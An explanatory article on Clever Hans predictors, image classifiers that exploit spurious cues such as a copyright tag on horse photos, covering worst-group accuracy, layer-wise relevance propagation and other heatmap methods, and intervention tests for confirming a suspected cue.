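# Clever Hans predictors: finding spurious cues with relevance heatmaps, and how pruning can change what a model relies on

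## What a Clever Hans predictor is and why test accuracy hides it

A Clever Hans predictor is a trained classifier that gives right answers for the wrong reason. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises horses by a photographer's tag in the picture. Such a model can score as well as a sound one when the test pictures carry the same tag, yet fail on pictures without it. Researchers look for this fault with relevance heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a single prediction. When engineers shrink a model they have already checked to reduce the computation it needs, they have to check it again, because the smaller model may rely on different features.

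### The horse

Clever Hans predictors are named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read and know the calendar, tapping out answers with a hoof. He also gave strangers correct answers when von Osten was absent, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran systematic experiments, which he published in German in 1907. The English edition, Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), includes the counts from these experiments.

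Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them and varied whether the questioner knew the number. When the questioner knew it, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. Pfungst also used large blinders, and Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner but only 6% of the 35 in which he could not. So Hans was getting the answer by watching the questioner. Pfungst then observed the questioners and found the signal. They leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, which started Hans tapping, and lifted their heads by a barely visible amount when he reached the right count, which stopped him. When Pfungst asked for 13 but deliberately stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

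Further demonstrations of the usual kind would never have exposed this, because in all of them the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view.

### A definition in two conditions

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse", to an input, such as a photograph. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, rather than by writing its rules by hand. They then count how often it is right on examples they held back, called the test set. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name of the horse Clever Hans to classifiers after finding one that used a source tag to recognise horses in PASCAL VOC, a public photograph collection.

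A model is a Clever Hans predictor, with respect to some cue, when two things hold:

1. Dependence: the model's correct predictions depend on the cue.
2. A broken link: the cue's connection to the label does not hold where people will use the model.

Published definitions of a Clever Hans predictor differ on whether the model must also do badly on data without the spurious correlation. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) includes this condition, defining it as a model that relies on uninformative artifacts and then does badly on data where those artifacts no longer correlate with the label. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, requires only that the model exploit features unintended for the task.

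An experiment can establish whether a model depends on a cue by removing the cue, adding it or swapping it for another, and measuring how much the output changes. The size of that change is the model's reliance on the cue. Inspecting the model cannot show whether the link between the cue and the label will break, because that depends on where the model will be used, which someone has to know.

### Three cases that test the definition

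The tag is easy to identify as spurious. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding spurious cues automatically, filters candidates by three criteria. A spurious cue should be able to exist without the object, should not be part of the object, and should not come with the object in all or almost all instances. The tag meets all three, since a photographer can stamp one on a picture of anything. It goes with horses only because of how somebody gathered the pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls such correlations sampling-induced.

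Hurdles beside a horse are a harder case. They get the same three answers, because a hurdle can stand in an empty arena or in front of a sprinter. But horses really do jump hurdles, so a new collection of photographs would show the connection again. The survey calls such a connection world-induced. Whether a model that uses hurdles is a Clever Hans predictor depends on its task. It probably isn't one if it sorts a show-jumping archive, though it could mislabel the odd photograph of an empty course. It is one if it has to find horses on farmland. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes the same situation with a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them, and points out that a sailing boat may lie on a trailer.

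*Navigating Shortcuts* calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is. On roughly this view, a horse detector should never use a hurdle as a cue, because a hurdle is not a horse. The survey also notes that relevance depends on the task. For example, when a model classifies landbirds and waterbirds, the background is spurious if the aim is to judge the bird but relevant if the aim is to judge the habitat. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out what researchers mean by "spurious". The most common criterion was failure to generalise (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), but researchers rarely named the data to which a correlation should generalise. Both criteria therefore depend on someone stating what the model is for. Asking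 whether the correlation breaks where the model is used has a practical advantage, because an inspector can collect pictures from that place.

Then there is the model that uses both the horse and the tag. Suppose, as a toy, that it adds 3 points for a horse's shape and 2 for a tag, and outputs "horse" when the total reaches some threshold. The threshold decides nearly everything:

| Points needed | Horse without a tag (3 points) | Car with a tag (2 points) |
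|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | "horse" (right) | "horse" (wrong) |
| 2.5 | "horse" (right) | "not horse" (right) |
| 4 | "not horse" (wrong) | "not horse" (right) |

Removing the tag from a tagged horse lowers the score by 2 points in every row, but the answer changes only in the bottom one. The fault in the top row doesn't show until someone pastes a tag onto a car. In the middle row, the answer survives removing the tag only if the picture is clear. A blurred horse worth 1 point passes only with a tag. Dependence on the tag comes in degrees and varies from picture to picture, so there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether a model is a Clever Hans predictor, but we can count how many answers change when the tag changes.

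Real classifiers show this mixture. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested models trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, on pictures with the object removed. Accuracy stayed high for classes such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball, so the surroundings were enough to identify them, but it was low for many dog breeds. High accuracy without the object does not prove that a model ignores the object when it is present, since the top row of the toy would behave the same way.

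### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a property of data, such as a tag that tends to appear with a particular label. A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits such a correlation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real use. Shortcut learning is the process by which a model acquires such a rule, and a Clever Hans predictor is the resulting model. In practice, authors use the terms interchangeably. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that groups working on the same fault under different names mostly cite work from their own group.

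Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal, but that meaning fits badly here. In Bell and Wang's example, the range of the tide and the brightness of the night vary together only because the phase of the moon drives both. A model that predicts one from the other would do fairly well, and it would not be a Clever Hans predictor under the definition above. Only 12 of the 287 papers used a causal criterion.

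### What the test score leaves out

A test set might contain 100 horses and 900 other pictures, with a tag on 95 of the horses and on none of the other pictures. A program that detects only tags finds 95 of the horses and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.5%. A model that recognizes the animal, tagged or not, might find 94 of the horses and mistake 9 other pictures for horses. Its accuracy is 98.5%, so a developer choosing by test accuracy picks the tag detector. On a set with the same mix of pictures but no tags, the tag detector finds no horses, yet its accuracy is still 90% because 900 of the 1,000 pictures contain no horse.

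A larger test set from the same source would not help. With 1,000 horses, about 950 would carry tags, so the score would be more precise but just as misleading. Delzer and Bender note that the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, usually contains the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, shape, number of white pixels and position all predicted the answer, so a network using any one of them would pass a test built the same way. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects.

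A spurious cue can even raise a model's score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to every "happy" clip in a set of emotional speech recordings. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, although the coughs made happiness no easier to hear. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random happy clip above a random clip of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

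The remedy is to split the score. Sort the test pictures by label and cue together, compute accuracy in each group, and report the lowest: this is worst-group accuracy. For the tag detector it is 0%, from the untagged horses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on Waterbirds, a set they made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. They trained the same standard image network in three ways:

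| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Between the first two rows, average accuracy falls by 1.6 points, a loss many engineers would accept for a smaller or faster model, but accuracy on the worst group falls by almost 39 points. Under standard settings, the network classified every training picture correctly, including those in the rare group, so training accuracy did not reveal the failure, which appeared only on new pictures.

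Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if somebody already suspects the cue and labels the pictures for it. The group that determines it may also be tiny. In the horse example that group has five pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy by 20 points. The group of tagged pictures without a horse is empty, so the tagged car goes untested. Worst-group accuracy also describes only the rare cases in the data. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of pictures inside the rare groups, the performance of one method that had led slightly on the original data dropped by about 34.7%.

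### Why training favours the easy cue

A neural network is made of layers of units called neurons. Neuron j multiplies each incoming number a_i by a weight w_ij, adds up the products and a constant b_j, and passes the sum through a fixed function ρ, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a_j = ρ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j), is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. Training by gradient descent changes all the weights a little at a time, each in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples.

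There is now a partial proof of why this procedure should prefer a tag to a horse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies two-layer networks on artificial inputs, each a list of d entries equal to +1 or −1. The true label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two entries differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR, rule). Neither entry reveals anything about the label alone, so the network must combine them. The third entry, x₃, plays the part of the tag and equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. Early in training, the weights for the cue and for the XOR rule both grow in proportion to their size, but the cue gets a head start larger by a factor of about √d and soon decides nearly every answer. Most examples are then right by a wide margin, so little error remains to drive further learning, and the XOR weights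 nearly stop growing. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with enough data for the network to have learned the XOR rule if there were no cue.

The proof applies only when the cue is nearly perfect, with λ shrinking towards zero as d grows, so it doesn't cover a case where a fixed 5% of horses are untagged. In simulations with 100 entries, the network still relied mainly on the cue when one example in ten broke the pattern. With more exceptions, the network eventually learned the XOR rule in a separate set of neurons, while other neurons kept using the cue.

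Photographs are messier than this, but the same bias probably applies. A tag looks the same every time, while a horse may face any way or be partly out of the frame, and *Navigating Shortcuts* reports that models tend to favour a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that neither larger models nor self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, solves the problem by itself.

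### Ways of changing a trained model

Developers usually modify a trained network. One way is fine-tuning, which means training it further, typically for a short time and often on a new task or a smaller set of examples. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds networks above by fine-tuning general image models on bird images.

Other changes compress the network so that it takes up less memory or needs less computation. The network before compression is called the dense model. Pruning removes parts of it. Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters (small pattern detectors that a network slides across the image) or attention heads (units that weigh one part of the input against another). Fine-tuning usually follows, to recover lost accuracy. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the large one. If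 the large network outputs "horse" for every image with the tag, the small one learns to do the same. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32.

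## How to compute a relevance heatmap

To make a relevance heatmap, we take the network's score for one label on one picture and divide it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the label and negative relevance as evidence against it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method.

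### From the score back to the pixels

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass. Neuron i contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij to neuron j, where a_i is neuron i's activation and w_ij is the weight of the connection, and the program stores all these contributions. The network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each label. Networks usually convert the logits into probabilities, but LRP normally uses the logits themselves. The user picks a label and sets the relevance of its output neuron equal to its logit.

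In the backward pass, each neuron j hands its relevance R_j down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

The fraction is neuron i's share of everything that flowed into neuron j. Neuron i usually feeds many neurons, so the outer sum adds up the relevance it receives from all of them. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, where it adds up the relevance of the red, green and blue values. Some networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small group. In those layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues send all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. The procedure takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

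The shares at each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same at every layer, and the pixel relevances add up to the score: Σ_p R_p = f(x). *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to newer image networks, treats this conservation property as the difference between a relevance map and a saliency heuristic. Conservation also lets us add up the relevance of a whole region. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) did this for 200 photographs of cats and dogs and found that the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. An inspector can do the same for the corner that holds a tag.

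### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a horse detector has just two inputs. The input s is 1 if the picture contains a horse's shape, and t is 1 if it contains a tag. There are two hidden neurons, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h1 = ReLU(2s + t)
- h2 = ReLU(−s + 3t)
- score for "horse" = h1 + 2·h2

For a tagged horse, s = 1 and t = 1, so h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and the score is 7.

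The backward pass first divides the 7 points between h1 and h2. Of these, h1 contributed 3 and h2 contributed 2 × 2 = 4, so those are their relevances. The shape added 2 to h1 and the tag added 1, so the shape receives 2 of h1's relevance and the tag receives 1. For h2, the shape added −1 and the tag added 3, for a total of 2, so their shares are −1/2 and 3/2. Multiplying these shares by h2's relevance of 4 gives −2 for the shape and 6 for the tag. In total, the shape's relevance is 2 − 2 = 0 and the tag's is 1 + 6 = 7, so the heatmap would show only the tag.

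A common variant of LRP counts only positive contributions. Nothing changes at h1, but at h2 the shape's −1 is ignored, so the tag receives all 4 points. The shape then ends with 2 and the tag with 5. These scores still add up to 7, and the network and picture are unchanged.

We can compare both maps with how much the score drops when we remove each input. Removing the tag (t = 0) lowers h1 to 2 and h2 to 0, so the score drops from 7 to 2, a loss of 5. Removing the shape (s = 0) lowers h1 to 1 but raises h2 to 3, so the score stays at 7. The basic rule matches the shape's loss of 0 but gives the tag 7 instead of 5. The positive-only rule matches the tag's loss of 5 but gives the shape 2 instead of 0. No rule that divides up all 7 points could match both losses, because they add up to only 5.

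How much the horse's shape adds to the score depends on the tag. In a picture without a tag, adding the shape raises the score from 0 to 2. In a tagged picture, it raises h1 by 2 and lowers h2 by 1, and since h2 counts double, the two effects cancel. Someone who saw only the basic map might therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not detect horses.

A heatmap is therefore a hypothesis about what the model relies on. Both maps would lead an inspector to suspect the tag, and removing the tag would confirm that the model relies on it. The maps differ on the shape, and examining either one more closely would not resolve the difference.

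### Choosing a propagation rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. They also warn that conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Their counterexample is a rule that splits the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The relevances still sum to the score, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, so evidence against the label appears as evidence for it. In the small network, this rule would credit the shape with activating h2, when the shape actually suppressed it.

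Two families of rules control how much the negative contributions count. The γ-rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before working out the shares. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. The αβ-rule handles the two signs separately: it hands out α times the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and takes back β times among the negative ones. The positive-only rule is α = 1, β = 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, h2 gives the tag 8 points and the shape −4. (At neurons without negative contributions, I keep the ordinary split here, since otherwise the total would double.)

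| Rule | Shape | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 7 |
| γ = 1 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (positive only) | 2 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | −2 | 9 |
| Shares by absolute size | 3 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 7, but the shape's relevance ranges from −2 to 3. The sign convention for β also differs between papers. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1, whereas the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) requires α − β = 1, so the tutorial's α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in the original paper.

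The basic rule is also numerically unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 3.01 and −3, the total is 0.01, and the shares are 301 and −300. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε, with the same sign as the total, to the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 3 and −3, but 99% of the neuron's relevance disappears. Gibaru and Nyiri measured a related instability in VGG-16, an image network. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00001 moved the basic rule's map by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06 to 0.11%.

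Conservation can fail in other ways too. Bach and colleagues include a neuron's constant b_j in the denominator, so it absorbs some relevance. If h1 had a constant of 1, its value would be 4 instead of 3, and a quarter of its relevance would not reach the inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues leave the constant out of the denominator, so its share goes to the inputs instead. The positive-only rule can also lose part of the score in networks whose hidden values can be positive or negative, as Gibaru and Nyiri found with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image network.

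Relevance is harder to compute for vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into patches, and their attention heads set how much each patch draws on the others. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that both these attention weights and the rescaling of each patch's numbers depend on the input, which breaks conservation. Treating the weights and the scaling as fixed during the backward pass restores conservation, but the map then omits whatever made the network attend to one patch rather than another. A cue that mainly affects where the network attends could therefore get too little relevance. A different method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

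In practice people mix rules, using one for the top layers, another for the middle and a special one for the pixels. *EVO-LRP* (2025) argues that nobody has rigorously validated these assignments. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, put four pictures into a grid and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the picture that matched the label. LRP could beat every other method they tried, but only with carefully chosen rules and settings, and the result also depended on the network's architecture. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) found that the effect of γ depends on the layer's position in the network and on the measure of quality. So probably no setting suits every model.

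### Why a gradient answers a different question

The oldest way to make a heatmap uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. For the tagged horse, the gradient is 0 for the shape and 7 for the tag, the same numbers that the basic LRP rule gave. They match because both inputs are 1, and in ReLU networks without constants the ε-rule reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods.

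The multiplication matters when an input is zero. For an untagged horse, s = 1 and t = 0, so the score is 2 and LRP assigns all of it to the shape. But the gradient for the tag is still 1, because adding a faint tag would raise the score, so a plain gradient map would highlight the empty corner. Samek and Müller write that sensitivity analysis, their name for the gradient method, explains the change in a prediction instead of the prediction itself.

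The gradient also doesn't predict the effect of a large change. In the tagged picture, the gradient for the tag is 7, but removing the tag lowers the score by only 5 points. As the tag fades from t = 1 to t = 0, h2 reaches zero at t = 1/3, and the score then falls more slowly.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on a network that plays the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A strong strategy is to clear a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks, scoring without further effort from the player. The network takes four recent frames as input and predicts the long-term reward of each possible move. This prediction is the score to be explained.

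The experimenters trained the network six times for 200 epochs, each of 100,000 updates, and saved a copy after every epoch. They gave all the copies the same 500 frames and measured the relevance per pixel on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, relative to the average pixel in the frame. In the LRP maps, the ball stood out first and the paddle a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel grew until about epoch 80, which fits how the networks played, since they began trying to dig tunnels after roughly 40 epochs. The gradient maps of the same networks never highlighted the tunnel, and they peaked beside the ball rather than on it. The experimenters explain that the gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the predicted reward most, much like the empty corner in the untagged picture.

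The comparison depends on the choice of LRP rule. Cleared bricks leave a black background, which the program stores as zero. Under the basic rule or the positive-only rule, a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance, so the tunnel would have been blank in those maps too. Lapuschkin and colleagues knew this and used the w²-rule for the lowest layer, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel's value. Elsewhere they used the positive-only rule. The result is good evidence that a gradient map can miss something a network has learned to exploit, but it does not show that every form of LRP would find it. A black tag on a photograph raises the same problem. Refilling the tunnel with bricks and measuring how far the predicted reward falls would test the network's reliance on the tunnel more directly than either map does.

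### Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME

Three other methods turn up regularly in checks for spurious cues. Integrated gradients was designed to fix the gradient's short sight. The user chooses a baseline picture x′, often a black one, and the program blends it step by step into the real picture x, averaging the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture, and is unrelated to the α of LRP. In practice, programs use 20 to 300 steps. The results add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the scores for the real picture and the baseline.

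The relevance scores depend on the baseline. With an empty picture as the baseline, the shape gets 0 and the tag gets 7 in the small network. If the baseline is the same horse without its tag, the shape gets 0 and the tag gets 5, which is exactly how much the output drops when the tag is removed. The second result is more useful, but you have to suspect the tag already to choose that baseline. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so black parts of a cue don't show up in the map. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture.

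Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. In a convolutional network, each filter in the last spatial layer produces a small grid of its responses to each part of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight for that filter, then adds up the weighted grids. It sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the label, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The resulting values do not add up to the score. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a small tag can easily share a cell with a hoof.

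LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. It divides the picture into segments, hides different combinations of them, records the score each time and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The small network has only four combinations, which score 0 with nothing visible, 2 with only the shape, 7 with only the tag and 7 with both. A straight-line fit that weights them equally gives the shape 1 and the tag 6, although LIME normally gives more weight to combinations close to the original picture. LIME can be slow. Samek and Müller reported in 2019 that it took several minutes to explain one prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the day. Its map also cannot separate a tag from the grass around it if both lie in the same segment.

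| Method | What it computes | Shape and tag in the small network | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Response to a tiny change in each pixel | 0 and 7 | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Average response on the way from a baseline, times the change in the pixel | 0 and 7 (empty baseline) | Pixel |
| LRP | Share of the score, passed back through the layers | 0 and 7, or 2 and 5 | Pixel |
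| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of filter responses in a late layer | Needs a spatial layer | Grid cell |
| LIME | Linear fit to scores with parts hidden | 1 and 6 (equal weights) | Segment |

All of the methods rank the tag first here because the tag dominates this network. When methods disagree about a real picture, they may simply be measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same score, for the same units of the picture and with comparable baselines, before concluding that the disagreement reveals something about the model.

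### What to decide and what to report

The person making a heatmap first has to choose which label to explain. Suppose the model classifies a tagged car as a horse. A map for "horse" would probably highlight the tag, while a map for "car" would show the evidence for a car, so anyone who looked only at the "car" map could miss the model's reliance on the tag. Samek and Müller point out that LRP can explain a prediction relative to an alternative, such as why the model chose "car" and not "truck". One way to do this is to start the backward pass from the difference between the two scores. The choice of label may affect the map less than one would hope, since Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rules differ in how much their maps depend on the label.

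A report needs to state the LRP rule used in each layer, with its settings. "We used LRP" is not enough to reproduce a map, as the table of rules shows. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, gives a usable description by specifying the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used a much smaller value, ε = 0.001. For integrated gradients, the report should also state the baseline.

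The layer at which the map stops also matters. Rao and colleagues note that Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last spatial layer, which is easier than tracing a score all the way back to the pixels. When they compared methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly disappeared. A tidy Grad-CAM map beside a speckled LRP map is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM is the better method.

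Heatmaps can also show negative relevance, as in the tissue study, which coloured evidence for a class red and evidence against it blue. The positive-only rule produces no negative relevance when it starts from a positive score, and taking absolute values makes evidence against the label look like evidence for it. This can hide spurious cues. In the map for "car", a horse tag may be strong evidence against the label, but a map without negative values would leave it blank.

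Colours can also mislead, because programs commonly divide every relevance by the largest absolute value in the picture. The pixel with that value always gets the full colour, even when the score is tiny. Bach and colleagues suggest using one scale across a set of images if the relative sizes matter. With separate scales, a tag with 5 points of relevance in one picture and half a point in another can look equally bright, so anyone comparing the two maps also needs the relevance values.

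## Confirming a suspected cue and searching a whole dataset for others

A bright spot on a heatmap suggests a cue that an inspector can test. The study that uncovered the horse tag tested it by editing pictures, and also found an unsuspected cue in aeroplane pictures.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that does not learn its own features. It describes small patches of a picture by the directions of their edges, then summarises those descriptions for the whole picture, for each of three strips and for each quarter. A separate linear classifier for each kind of object takes these summaries as input. The second was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC pictures.

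The test scores gave no reason to suspect the horse detector. They are average precisions, which approach 100% when a model ranks nearly every picture containing the object above those without it.

| Model | Horse | Mean over 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector classifier | 80.45% | 59.99% |
| Neural network | 81.60% | 72.12% |

In the heatmaps for "horse", the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. The experimenters then looked through the pictures and found such tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tagged pictures came from a single online collection. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

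When the experimenters cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in that corner vanished, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network's score and heatmap hardly changed, which suggests that the horse was still recognisable after the edit. The experimenters then pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly. Its answer changed from "car" to "horse", so the tag could produce that answer with no horse in the picture.

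The study illustrates these edits with individual pictures and doesn't count how many tagged horses the classifier would have missed without the tag. The experimenters got some broader evidence by measuring each model's recall, the share of horses it found, separately for tagged and untagged test horses. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher for the tagged horses, while the neural network's was about the same for both. The tag can't account for the whole score of 80%, since four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of the untagged pictures come from show-jumping events, and in those the heatmaps highlighted the hurdles.

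Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the models relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarises parts of the picture separately, which makes it easy to give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The neural network was first trained on ImageNet, which includes many animals, among them zebras and sorrel horses, so it had good features for horses before it was trained on the tagged pictures. They report no experiment testing either explanation. One way to test the second would be to train the same network from scratch on PASCAL VOC.

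### A procedure for testing a cue

The study can serve as a model for other checks, with one addition:

1. Suspect a cue. Describe it precisely and count how often it appears with each label.
2. Remove it from pictures that contain it, and record how the score and the answer change.
3. Insert it into pictures of other things, in the position where it usually appears.
4. Make an equal change elsewhere in the same pictures, such as covering a patch of the same size in another corner.

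These edits are called intervention tests. Removing the tag shows whether the model will miss untagged horses, and adding it shows whether the model will mistake tagged cars for horses. The two effects can differ in size. In the two-input network used earlier to illustrate LRP, removing the tag from a tagged horse lowers the score by 5 points, but adding a tag to a picture with neither a horse nor a tag raises it by 7.

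Insertion is usually easier to do well. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so anyone who removes it has to invent a replacement. A clumsy replacement may change the score by itself. For either kind of edit, they measure a model's sensitivity to the cue as the average size of the change in its output over N pictures:

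S = (1/N) Σ |f(h(x)) − f(x)|

Here f(x) is the score for picture x, and h(x) is the same picture after the edit. The formula doesn't account for the direction of each change. If a tag adds 3 points in half the pictures and subtracts 3 in the other half, S is 3, although the average change is zero. Both figures are worth reporting, along with the number of answers that changed.

Step 4 adds an equal change elsewhere in the image as a control. Suppose that covering the tag makes a model miss 60 of 100 tagged horses, and covering a patch of the same size in another corner makes it miss 5. Then most of the loss comes from the tag. If covering the second patch made it miss 55, the model would be bad at handling covered patches in general, and we would learn almost nothing about tags from the test. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report a control of this kind for the horse tag. The neural network's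 score stayed steady, so the edit did not spoil the picture for every model, but the Fisher vector classifier might still be unusually sensitive to edits.

Comparing pictures that happen to have a cue with pictures that don't is a weaker test. Both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but these pictures also often showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, with a tall, narrow outline, so the difference in recall could come from the hurdle or the pose. In such pictures, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the hurdle. Painting out the hurdles would separate the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose, but the study does not report doing so. The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relies on hurdles is therefore weaker than the evidence for the tag.

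An experimenter can also plant a cue and vary how often it appears in the training data. This is useful for checking a heatmap method, because the experimenter knows which pixels the map should highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a small patch linked to the label "dog" in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The study inserted the same patch into pictures of ships and counted how many the model classified as dogs. It also made maps that trace a prediction back to features of the training pictures, and found that the share of the top 10% of pixels falling inside the patch rose as the patch became more common in training.

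### Measuring how much relevance falls on a region

"The heatmap lights up the tag" is a vague statement, and it is hard to compare between pictures. Relative relevance puts a number on it:

r = (relevance on the region / total relevance) × (area of the picture / area of the region)

Suppose a tag covers 2% of a picture and receives 40% of the relevance. Its relative relevance is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, so the average pixel in the tag has 20 times the relevance of the average pixel in the picture. A value of 1 means that the region's share of the relevance equals its share of the area. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this measure to follow the ball, the paddle and the tunnel in the Breakout experiment. Dividing by the total relevance mattered there because better-trained networks predicted higher rewards, which increased the total.

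The highest possible relative relevance depends on the size of the region. It is 50 for a tag that covers 2% of the picture and 1,000 for one that covers 0.1%. If the smaller tag has a relative relevance of 20, it holds only 2% of the total relevance, so it makes sense to report the plain share as well.

Negative relevance can also make the ratio huge, because the total is close to zero when evidence for and against the label nearly cancels. Even in the small network, one LRP rule gave the tag 9 points out of a total of 7, a share of 129%. The Breakout maps avoided this problem because they were made mostly with the positive-only rule. For maps with both signs, an inspector can compute the ratio from positive relevance only, provided the report says so.

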